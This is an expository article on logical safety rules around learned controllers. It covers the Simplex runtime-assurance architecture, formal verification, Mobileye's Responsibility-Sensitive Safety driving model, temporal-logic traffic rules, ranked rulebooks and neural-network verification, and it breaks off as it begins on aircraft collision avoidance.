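# Logical safety rules in automated vehicles and military decision systems

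## How written rules are placed around a learned controller

Logical safety rules state what a machine must always or never do, precisely enough that a computer can test them while the machine runs. Engineers use them to constrain software whose behaviour nobody wrote down, especially neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. The best-known use is in automated vehicles. Some military aircraft carry systems of the same design, and the approach could extend to weapons and to the software that advises commanders.

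A car on a two-lane motorway is stuck behind a lorry at 22 metres per second. A neural network outputs a plan to move into the left lane, where another car is 20 metres back and approaching at 30 metres per second. The gap is closing at 8 metres per second and will be gone in 2.5 seconds, but the manoeuvre takes about 4. A small program does this calculation and rejects the plan, and a second simple program keeps the car in its lane behind the lorry. The network may output the same plan a tenth of a second later, and the first program will keep rejecting it until the gap is big enough.

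The network here is the learned controller, a component whose mapping from input to action comes from data rather than from a programmer. The requirement that the gap must outlast the manoeuvre is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. The safety envelope is the set of states and actions that the requirement permits. The checker is the program that does the division, and the fallback controller is the lane-keeping program. The learned controller, checker and fallback controller working together are called runtime assurance.

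Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar system in simulation. They trained a network by trial and reward to drive in two-lane traffic, and even after training had settled, 3.46% of trials ended in a collision. They then added a supervisor that predicts whether nearby human drivers will change lanes and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Collisions during training, which had ended about 14.5% of training epochs, fell to zero. Some of the original crashes happened because another car cut in suddenly, which checking the gap for the car's own lane change cannot prevent. The supervisor needed a model of human drivers to prevent those crashes, so the zero-collision result depends on the accuracy of that model.

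A planner may also have several alternatives to fall back on. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a planner that ranks the manoeuvres that fit the situation, tests their commands in order and executes the first that passes. The last resort, such as an emergency stop, does not have to pass the check, because the car must always have some command to execute. The planner therefore relies on the designer's earlier judgement that the last resort would be safe in that situation.

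Companies developing automated vehicles have begun pairing learned controllers with separate safety systems. NVIDIA describes its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network (one trained system that goes from sensor data to driving) running alongside a "classical safety stack". Waymo describes a validation layer that checks its learned planner's output. Mobileye has published a set of driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that such a checker can enforce.

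### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the standard form of this arrangement in 2001. He was asking how best to spend a development budget on reliability. Foo's slides on Sha's article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explain his reasoning that complexity causes bugs and every budget is finite. In Sha's simple model, splitting a team's effort across three versions of a program and letting them vote nearly always did worse than putting all the effort into one version. It helped to have a core component simple enough to be reliable, which could guarantee the critical functions while something more complicated did the rest.

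In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange items but never add, delete or alter them, then check in one pass that the list is in order. If it is not, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is right whatever the fast program does, and would still be right if a person took the fast program's place.

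Vehicles are a harder case, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha used a weaker test, which is whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system allows it, even though it may not be correct.

To build such a system, engineers first write down the operating limits, such as a maximum engine speed or a minimum distance, and call the states within them admissible. They then design the simple controller, giving up performance for stability, and work out its recovery region, which is the set of admissible states from which it can take over, stay within the limits and bring the system back to where it should be. The 2001 version does this with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a value that keeps falling while the simple controller is running, much as a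 ball loses height in a bowl. A level line of that function encloses an ellipsoid, and a system that starts inside it under the simple controller stays inside. The complex controller, for which Foo lists neural networks as a candidate, normally runs the system. Decision logic monitors the state and switches to the simple controller at the edge of the ellipsoid.

The system has to switch to the fallback controller before it reaches the operating limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting walls, but it can no longer avoid the crash. A car at speed *v* whose brakes can deliver a deceleration *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. With *b* at 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres at 100 miles per hour,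 so the fallback controller can prevent the crash only if it takes over at least that far from the wall.

The checker also needs a margin to cover the time between checks. At 20 metres per second the same car needs 25 metres to stop. If the checker runs ten times a second and the network can accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the car could be 2 metres further on and slightly faster by the next check, so the checker has to intervene with about 27.8 metres left. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin that depends on the time step and how fast the state can change.

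Most of the difficulty lies in finding that region. If engineers draw it too large, the guarantee no longer holds, and if they draw it too small, the checker keeps interrupting the network unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats this as the main constraint on safe switching. One way to ease this constraint is to replace the advance proof of the fallback controller with checks while the system runs, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. This allows even the fallback to be a neural network. The fallback also depends on the vehicle. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, and Hobbs and colleagues point to safe loiter circles as a substitute.

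The untrusted controller in this design can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a runtime assurance system in which the pilot is the main controller, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

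*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for applying the same loop to much larger networks. It covers vehicles and drones that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. The approach is called neuro-symbolic because networks turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and relations, on which logical rules can then operate. Testing supplies thresholds for the checker, which are not guarantees, and formal proof supplies the constraints. The checker can either switch to the safe controller or act as a shield, which rejects or modifies a single action and leaves the network in charge. Zheng and colleagues call the principle a separation of capability from authority, meaning that the network proposes actions but keeps its power to act only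 while the conditions for trusting it hold. The agenda lists the step from raw perception to a correct symbolic description among the open problems.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Three families of method matter here.

In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a set of states and the moves between them, and a program explores every sequence of moves to check whether a property holds. For a Simplex system, the states might be "network drives", "fallback drives" and "handover under way", and the property might be that a lost message never leaves the car with neither the network nor the fallback driving. If the property fails, the program returns the exact sequence that breaks it. Checking becomes harder as the system grows, because each added component multiplies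 the number of states.

In theorem proving, people derive the property from axioms and definitions, as in a geometry proof, using software that helps them and checks every step. One proof can cover infinitely many cases, showing for example that at every speed *v* and braking strength *b*, a car that starts braking at least *v*²/2*b* away stops in time. This takes far more skilled labour. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation under Sha, model-checked a specification of Simplex and also described the architecture in higher-order logic, which many theorem provers use.

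Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible present states, since no sensor is exact, and calculates a set large enough to contain every state the system could reach within, say, two seconds. If that set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for those two seconds. If it does contain one, the danger may be real, or the set may include states the system could never reach. The calculation can be fast enough to run on board. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the safety controller takes over whenever the car's reachable set meets an obstacle or the reachable set of another car. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* combines a short reachability calculation at each time step with a recoverable region proved in advance, and applies both to a car that must obey stop signs.

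Every result from these methods holds only if its assumptions hold. For the car and the wall, the assumptions are that the wall stands still, that the sensor does not overstate the distance, that the checker runs on time and that the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road the brakes might deliver only 4, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second would then need 50 metres to stop instead of 25. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to that car on that road. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that guarantees derived from a model are void when the real system departs significantly from it.

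### Weapons and advice

In military systems, what a rule can constrain depends on who acts. An autonomous weapon system, roughly as the US Defense Department's directive on the subject defines it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A rule around such a weapon constrains an action. The checker can block the release of a munition when the target is outside an authorised area or the authorised period has ended, and the fallback is to hold fire or break off the attack.

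The parallel with the car is imperfect. A munition may be impossible to call back once it has left the aircraft, so the checker must have all the facts it needs before release. Holding fire can also be unsafe, for instance when a missile is heading towards the ship that would fire.

A decision-support system ranks, classifies or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person, so a rule can constrain only the recommendation or its display. It might withhold a proposed target whose location data are more than an hour old, or make the screen show a nearby hospital next to the proposal. Engineers could prove that the warning always appears, but not that the officer reads it or, with forty recommendations to get through, gives it any weight. The F-16's checker acted after the pilot and could overrule one who was unconscious, but in decision support the person acts after the checker, so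 a proof about the software cannot cover the final decision.

### Readable, provable, safe

Advocates of written rules often conflate three claims: that people can read the rules, that engineers can prove things about them, and that the rules make the whole system safe.

The lane-change rule is readable and its decisions are auditable, meaning that an investigator with the logged speeds and distances can redo the division and see why the checker refused. But the distances probably came from a perception network that nobody can read, so the investigator cannot audit how they were produced. A readable rule is also not necessarily provable. Zheng and colleagues use "maintain a safe distance" as an example of a requirement that has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context and assumptions. A provable rule may also be unreadable, since a judge may not understand a twelve-dimensional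 ellipsoid even if it comes with an excellent proof.

Safety of the whole system requires more than either. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the system's description of the scene. All the later reasoning may be formally correct but based on a scene that doesn't match the real one. The checker also has to work. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component runs on time and functions correctly despite those faults. Hobbs and colleagues write that an assured mechanism guarantees safety for the entire system and for all time, whatever the main controller does, but also that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in that controller. I think these claims are compatible, because the guarantee applies to a mathematical model, while confidence in the controller is needed for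 an actual aircraft.

A more basic objection is that hand-written rules are brittle and measured performance is better evidence. People who build checkers grant part of this. Chen and colleagues say that traffic is too changeable for anyone to list every scenario and hard-code a response. Weast concedes in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, a set of slides promoting Mobileye's rules, that breaking a traffic rule can sometimes be safer. Rules then need exceptions, which need exceptions of their own. A count of crashes per mile avoids this problem because it reflects the effects of the sensors, the brakes, the other drivers and whatever else a proof has to assume, including things nobody thought of.

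That argument is strong where crashes are common enough to count, but weak where they are very rare. Commercial aviation sets a threshold of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The old count also may not apply to a new version of the software, whereas a proof about the checker still holds if the network changes, provided the checker and its assumptions stay the same.

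Measurements can also support the use of rules. *SafetyNet* (2021) reported that, in simulation, adding a rule-based fallback layer to a learned driving planner cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%. The car also drove more cautiously, which increased passive behaviour by 29.5%. The disagreement is therefore more about the remaining failures than about whether to measure. A checker is worth the added caution if most of those failures break a rule that somebody could have written beforehand, but a better rulebook will do little if most are like the missing pedestrian.

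## Proof of a driving rule: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to write down in advance what a car must never do in traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) defined careful driving in equations of motion and argued that a car that meets this definition will never cause a crash. All three worked at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and automated-driving technology and was owned by Intel. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the model because it would gain if regulators adopted a rule that its technology already follows.

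A proof would also reduce the need for road testing. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) calls statistical argument a last resort and claims that, because the model can be proven correct, testing only has to show that the software matches it. This claim leaves out whether the model's assumptions hold on real roads, which no proof within the model can show.

The case against using miles driven to demonstrate safety is stronger, for the same reason as in aviation. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want automated cars to be a thousand times safer, and they estimate that demonstrating this would take some 30 billion miles of driving.

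Their alternative starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No driver can promise never to be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. Drivers instead make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. RSS writes those assumptions down, in five rules:

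1. Never run into the back of the car ahead.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving across in front of them.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Drive with extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever this is possible without causing a different one.

### The following distance

The rule against hitting someone from behind is the easiest to turn into arithmetic. The gap between two cars is safe if the rear car would still stop short of the front car when the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The calculation assumes that the rear car may accelerate during its reaction time, then brakes at no less than an agreed rate until it stops.

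Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The reaction time is *ρ*, the greatest acceleration during it is *a*, the weakest braking of the rear car is *b*, and the hardest braking of the front car is *B*. While reacting, the rear car travels *vρ*, plus another ½*aρ*² if it accelerates. It is then moving at *v* + *aρ* and needs (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The front car travels *w*²/(2*B*) before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The minimum gap is therefore

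*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative.

For example, two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes half a second to react, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and the front car may brake at up to 8. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 metres while reacting and reaches 21.5 metres per second, while the front car stops in 25 metres. If the rule assumes that the rear car then brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, and the minimum gap is about 43 metres. If the rule assumes 8, it needs another 28.9 metres, and the minimum gap is about 14 metres.

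The formula and its proof are the same in both cases. At this speed, a gap of 43 metres is 2.2 seconds, which fits the two to three seconds that new drivers learn to leave, according to Mobileye. A gap of 14 metres is 0.7 seconds, which is tailgating by that standard. Other parameters matter as much. Raising the reaction time from half a second to one second increases the 14-metre gap to 30 metres.

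The guarantee also holds only if the assumptions do. Suppose a car keeps the 14-metre gap and the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. In the worst case, the rear car follows the rule and still hits the front car at about 9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. The rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes are, so a higher *B* covers more cases but makes the car drive more cautiously. If *B* were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and they accept that traffic could not flow normally. They conclude that regulators should set the parameters.

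The proof also assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*, so that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. Suppose an automated car with good brakes (*b* = 8) follows a lorry that is assumed to brake at no more than 4 (*B* = 4). If both are travelling at 20 metres per second, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car is still reacting when the lorry starts to slow, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres to avoid touching it. An engineer who sets *b* higher for an automated car because it has better brakes, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, would have to check for this case.

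### Danger and the proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance between two cars is below the minimum, even if a crash is unlikely. With the cautious setting above, a car following at 42 metres is in a dangerous situation, although nothing will happen unless the car in front brakes hard.

The car must then carry out what RSS calls the proper response. During the reaction time it may accelerate at no more than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off again while the situation is dangerous. RSS fits the arrangement of learned controller, checker and fallback controller. The minimum distance marks the edge of the safety envelope, the checker compares it with the measured gap, and the proper response defines what the fallback must do. Mobileye describes RSS as a layer separate from the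 car's learned decision-making, and researchers have wrapped it around learned planners in simulation.

Cars can also collide sideways, so the model includes a minimum lateral distance. This distance must be large enough to leave a small margin between two cars that drift towards each other with limited acceleration during the reaction time and then brake sideways until the drift stops. The margin is needed because no car holds a perfectly straight line within its lane.

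Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars side by side are already too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and the response is to stop drifting. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so the danger begins when the gap between them becomes too short, and the rear car has to brake.

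At junctions the model gives one route priority. A car on the other route must be able to stop before it enters, or the two cars must be able to cross the shared part of the junction at different times. But priority does not allow a driver to hit someone. If a car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a car with a green light must brake if it has enough room. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* confirms that a car that drove into the blocked junction would be at fault under RSS.

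### Why obedient cars do not collide

The proof is by induction over time. A car sets off with a safe gap in front of it. It cannot hit the car ahead while the gap is safe, so before any collision there must be a first moment when the gap becomes too small. At that moment the gap is still just large enough for the proper response to work, because the formula defines the minimum safe gap that way. The car responds and either recovers a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead. The same argument applies from the next safe moment, so no collision occurs however long the journey is.

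Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle traffic with many vehicles by considering the car and one neighbour at a time. Each neighbour puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. This works because the response never requires a car to speed up. If the rules also told drivers to accelerate a little when someone approached fast from behind, that instruction could conflict with the need to slow for a braking car ahead. The software would then have to reason about all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation.

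"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" uses the pairwise argument to prove a stronger result, called utopia, that nobody would collide if every road user followed the rules. The paper proves this first for a road with parallel lanes, then for junctions and places where drivers cannot see one another.

RSS defines responsibility for an accident as failing to respond properly, so the claim that a car following the rules never causes an accident is true by definition. The substantive part of the proof shows that a car can always follow the rules, that the rules never require conflicting actions, and that there would be no collisions if every car followed them. Human drivers will not all follow them, so on an actual road the main remaining guarantee is that the car will not hit the one in front, and this holds only while the car in front brakes no harder than *B*.

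### Blame and harm

A car can therefore satisfy RSS and still be in a serious crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway following another at a distance that is safe behind a moving vehicle. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary third car. If there is another car beside the following car, it may be unable to avoid the stationary one. At 30 metres per second, it needs 45 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 10 metres per second squared.

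Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets a following car assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. It does not require the following car to leave enough room for a stationary vehicle hidden by the car ahead, because drivers on ordinary motorways often keep much shorter distances. If the assumption is false, the car ahead can swerve around a stationary vehicle too late for the following car to stop. Nobody is clearly responsible for the resulting crash, because the driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision.

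The difference between avoiding blame and avoiding harm is greater for pedestrians. When a person is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green, RSS lets the car assume that the person will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed. The car must brake if the person steps out at a safe distance, but it is not responsible for hitting someone who steps out closer than that. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, would still be moving at about 29 kilometres per hour when it hit someone who had stepped out 15 metres ahead. A regulator who wants to limit injuries therefore can't rely only on whether the car followed the rules.

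On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and the car has to allow for them moving in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a half-second reaction time and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. Under these assumptions, a car must be able to stop at least half a metre from a person standing in the road. For someone running at 10 kilometres per hour, they give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but their formula gives only about 5 with the same parameters. The larger figure is safer for the runner, but they should explain the threefold difference because regulators are meant to enforce the rule.

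People hidden behind parked cars are harder still to account for. A car that allowed for a child running out at any speed from behind every parked van would hardly move. The model therefore limits how fast hidden road users are assumed to move, and a car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody will dart out from behind it faster than that. The limits depend on the location on the map. In Mobileye's example, a car should expect pedestrians to step into the road near a school but need not on a main thoroughfare. This answers part of the objection, because the rule can be as strict as a local authority wants, but it does not help a child who runs out on a street where the map gives the car no reason to expect children.

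RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident even when someone else has behaved badly, provided it can do so without causing another collision. If another car cuts in too closely, the car behind must brake although it did nothing wrong. RSS therefore requires more than avoiding blame, as its defenders can point out, but the proofs don't establish how often this extra effort will succeed.

### What others have proved

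In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) rebuilt the following-distance proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They described the two cars as a short program that repeats any number of times. If the gap is at least the minimum, each car may choose any acceleration within its limits. If the gap is smaller, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion.

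The proof has to show that no run of this program ever puts the rear car ahead of the front one. It uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the program. The invariant is that the rear car, braking as weakly as the rule allows, would stop behind the point where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as the rule expects. Because this is always true, the cars cannot meet.

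Strauss and Mitsch proved the same result for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake. With the cautious parameters above, two cars at 20 metres per second would need about 136 metres between them. They also proved that the minimum distances cannot be shortened, because if the cars start any closer, some behaviour that the rules permit ends in a collision. The 43 metres above can therefore be reduced only by choosing different parameters.

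The safety proof covers a general program that lets a car choose any permitted acceleration. The controller in an actual car has to pick one, so the proof does not automatically apply to it. Strauss and Mitsch showed that a particular controller reaches only states that the general program can also reach, so the safety result applies to that controller too. They then translated such controllers into Python, with a proof that the translation is correct. That proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, a limitation they acknowledge and suggest addressing with interval arithmetic.

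They also generated monitors from the model. A monitor raises an alarm when the cars do something the model does not allow. In one simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, early enough for the proper response to have prevented the crash. Monitors are useful for learned controllers because they work without information about how the controller made its decision.

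The machine-checked proof covers only straight-line motion. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for future work because a car can reverse its sideways drift without first stopping, so the same pattern of proof does not work. They also left out tyre friction. They did not check the rules on cutting in, priority and visibility, or the result that no collisions happen if everyone obeys the rules.

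*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), which introduces the model with attention to its logical foundations, cites several other lines of work. One encodes self-driving as a benchmark, a shared test problem on which developers can compare verification tools. Others extend the model to uncertain perception or calibrate it on recordings of human driving.

Another extension deals with the fact that a car that only brakes never arrives. Suppose a car has to cross a lane of traffic and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. Braking whenever the situation is dangerous would keep it from hitting anyone, but it might miss the place. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a goal-aware version of RSS, written in a logic whose statements have the form

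[*P*] *α* [*Q*] : *S*.

This means that if *P* is true when the manoeuvre *α* begins, the manoeuvre will finish, *Q* will be true at the end, and *S* will be true throughout. For a car following another, *P* could be that the gap is at least the minimum, *α* could be reacting and braking, *Q* could be that the car has stopped, and *S* could be that the cars do not touch. For the pull-over, *Q* includes stopping at the right place.

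The logic lets engineers prove a long manoeuvre in pieces. If a lane change always ends in a state from which the car can safely brake to its stopping place, engineers can combine a proof of the lane change with a proof of the braking to prove the whole manoeuvre. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to intersections. Both works stress that engineers have to derive a separate rule for each kind of scenario. Splitting scenarios into parts reduces the work, but someone still has to identify each scenario.

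### Who sets the numbers

In 2022, the IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions that a safety model makes about other road users. For a set of common situations, such as following another car or approaching a place where a pedestrian may be hidden, it lists the quantities that the model must assume limits for, including how hard the car ahead might brake and how fast a hidden road user might be moving. The standard does not set the values of these limits or require developers to use RSS.

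A developer can therefore state every assumption on the list and still choose convenient numbers. In the example with both cars at 20 metres per second and the rear car braking at 4 metres per second squared, a developer would keep a gap of 35 metres if it assumed that the front car would brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, and 48 metres if it assumed 10. The standard does let a regulator see the difference and ask about it. A Chinese industry alliance went further towards a single model. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, the alliance's 2019 standard takes its minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS.

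Whether RSS makes cars too conservative, as some complain, also depends on the numbers chosen. In heavy traffic, a gap of 43 metres leaves room for another car to move in. When one does, the situation may become dangerous, and the RSS car has to brake, which opens another gap. The driver who cut in is at fault, but the RSS car's passengers arrive late, and drivers behind them have to brake as well.

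Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid this. They reject, for example, a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to slow down, because such a car would block traffic in most societies. Mobileye argues that RSS permits assertive manoeuvres that learned planners would not make because they are often too cautious. It cites its test fleet in Jerusalem as evidence but gives no figures. The claim may be true for some parameters, but a developer cannot have both the 14-metre gap and the protection that the 43-metre gap gives against weak brakes.

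### Traffic law in temporal logic

RSS is an interpretation of a general duty of care. Traffic codes also contain hundreds of more specific rules. Researchers have translated some of them into temporal logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic for stating when something must be true. The operator **G** means "at every moment from now on", and **O** means "at some moment in the past", optionally within a time limit. In 2020, Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used a temporal logic to formalise German motorway rules.

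German law requires drivers, as a rule, to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop even if it brakes suddenly. A simplified translation is

**G** ( follows(*car*, *other*) ∧ ¬**O**[0, 3 s] cuts_in(*other*, *car*) → gap(*car*, *other*) ≥ *d* ).

At every moment, if the car is following another vehicle and that vehicle has not cut in during the last three seconds, the gap must be at least *d*. The RSS formula can supply *d*. A program can check this rule against every entry in a log of positions and speeds and report the first moment it is broken.

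The three seconds are not in the statute, but the translator has to add something like them, because otherwise a careful driver would break the law whenever someone pulled in too closely ahead. The statute allows for such cases with the words "as a rule", but a computer needs an exact limit. The same section forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. To translate that, somebody has to list the compelling reasons, and a court may later accept one that is not on the list.

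Another weakness of temporal logic is that if a car follows too closely for even one second, the formula above is false for the whole journey, however well the car drives afterwards. The formula also doesn't state what the car should do next. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is better suited to that question. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) uses it to encode some of the RSS rules as obligations for the car. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that RSS forbids aggressive driving but permits assertive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a society accepts.

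*Algorithmic Ethics* also objects that Mobileye expressed its model in equations of motion without formalising the rules logically, so nobody could derive their consequences. This is unfair as a criticism of the following-distance rule, whose consequences Strauss and Mitsch later derived with a theorem prover. It is fairer as a criticism of rules such as "right of way is given, not taken", where the difficulty is working out what each driver owes the other. The deontic analyses deliberately leave out the equations and cover only the part of the software that makes decisions such as whether to change lanes. They can show that two duties conflict, but not whether the car has room to brake.

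### When rules conflict

Mobileye has described its fifth rule in two conflicting ways. In 2019 it wrote that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so safely and legally. Its general page on RSS has the car swerve into the next lane even where this breaks rules about lane lines or shoulders, because avoiding a crash comes first. Suppose an object falls onto the road, and the only free space is across a solid line. Under the 2019 version, the car must brake and may hit the object, but under the general page's version it must swerve across the line.

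Censi and colleagues, at the automated-driving company nuTonomy, proposed in 2019 that developers settle such conflicts with a rulebook, a ranked set of rules. Each possible plan gets a score for how badly it violates each rule. The car compares two plans on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ and chooses the plan that violates that rule less. Developers may leave some rules unranked relative to each other, and the car then needs another way to choose when one plan does better on one of those rules and the second plan does better on another.

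Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane next to a solid line. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from people, stay on the right side of solid lines and make progress. The car could wait, cross the line, or squeeze past the van within its lane and pass too close to the driver, who is unloading. Squeezing past is worse than either of the other plans because it violates the rule about people. Crossing the line is worse than waiting because the rule about solid lines ranks above progress. The car therefore waits for as long as the van blocks the lane.

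Ranking progress above solid lines would get the car moving, but the car would also cross the line to save half a second, because even a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. A developer could count a delay as a violation only after, say, thirty seconds. The car would then behave sensibly at the van, but somebody would have to choose and defend another number. An investigator could at least read the ranking and the thirty-second limit afterwards, which would not be possible if a neural network had learned the same compromise from examples.

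Rulebooks can also permit a car to cause one collision to prevent another, which RSS does not allow. For example, if the score for collisions reflects their severity, a car might gently hit a parked vehicle to avoid hitting a person. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye says it left this option out of RSS on purpose but could add it if society wanted, by assigning responsibility for all the collisions to whoever started the chain of events.

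## Proofs about neural networks and the filters that override them

A car would not need a checker if engineers could prove that its network never proposes an unsafe action. They can sometimes prove such claims for small networks. A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a claim about all its outputs is a mathematical claim. It can be provable even if nobody understands why the network has its particular weights.

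### From network to constraints

Much of this research deals with networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to get a number *z*. Its output *y*, written ReLU(*z*), is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise. So either *z* ≥ 0 and *y* = *z*, or *z* ≤ 0 and *y* = 0. Choosing one of these cases for every unit turns the network into a list of linear equations and inequalities, which ordinary software can solve quickly.

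A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, searches for a counterexample. It adds constraints to the list requiring that the input be permitted and that the output break the required property. If the list has no solution under any choice of descriptions, the property holds for every permitted input. A solution gives an input on which the network breaks the property, and an engineer can confirm this by running the network on that input.

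Verification is difficult because each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore calculate bounds to settle as much as they can before they split any unit into its cases.

For example, suppose a network with two units outputs ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), with *x* between 0 and 2, and the output must never exceed 1.5. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value of each part. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove the property because it combines the largest value of ReLU(*x*), which occurs at *x* = 2, with the smallest value of ReLU(*x* − 1), which occurs only when *x* is 1 or less.

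Splitting the second unit into cases removes the problem. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and the result is *x*. When *x* is between 1 and 2, the result is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The true range is 0 to 1, so the property holds.

A better way to calculate bounds gets the same answer without splitting, because it keeps *x* in the formula. Over this range, ReLU(*x* − 1) is at least 0, at least *x* − 1 and at most *x*/2. Subtracting it from *x* therefore gives at least *x*/2 and at most the smaller of *x* and 1, so the result is between 0 and 1. In deeper networks, these bounds get looser with every layer, and the verifier still has to split some units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current tools combine repeated splitting with linear bounds like these, calculated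 on graphics processors.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of these methods comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The advice comes from large tables that an optimisation program calculated in advance.

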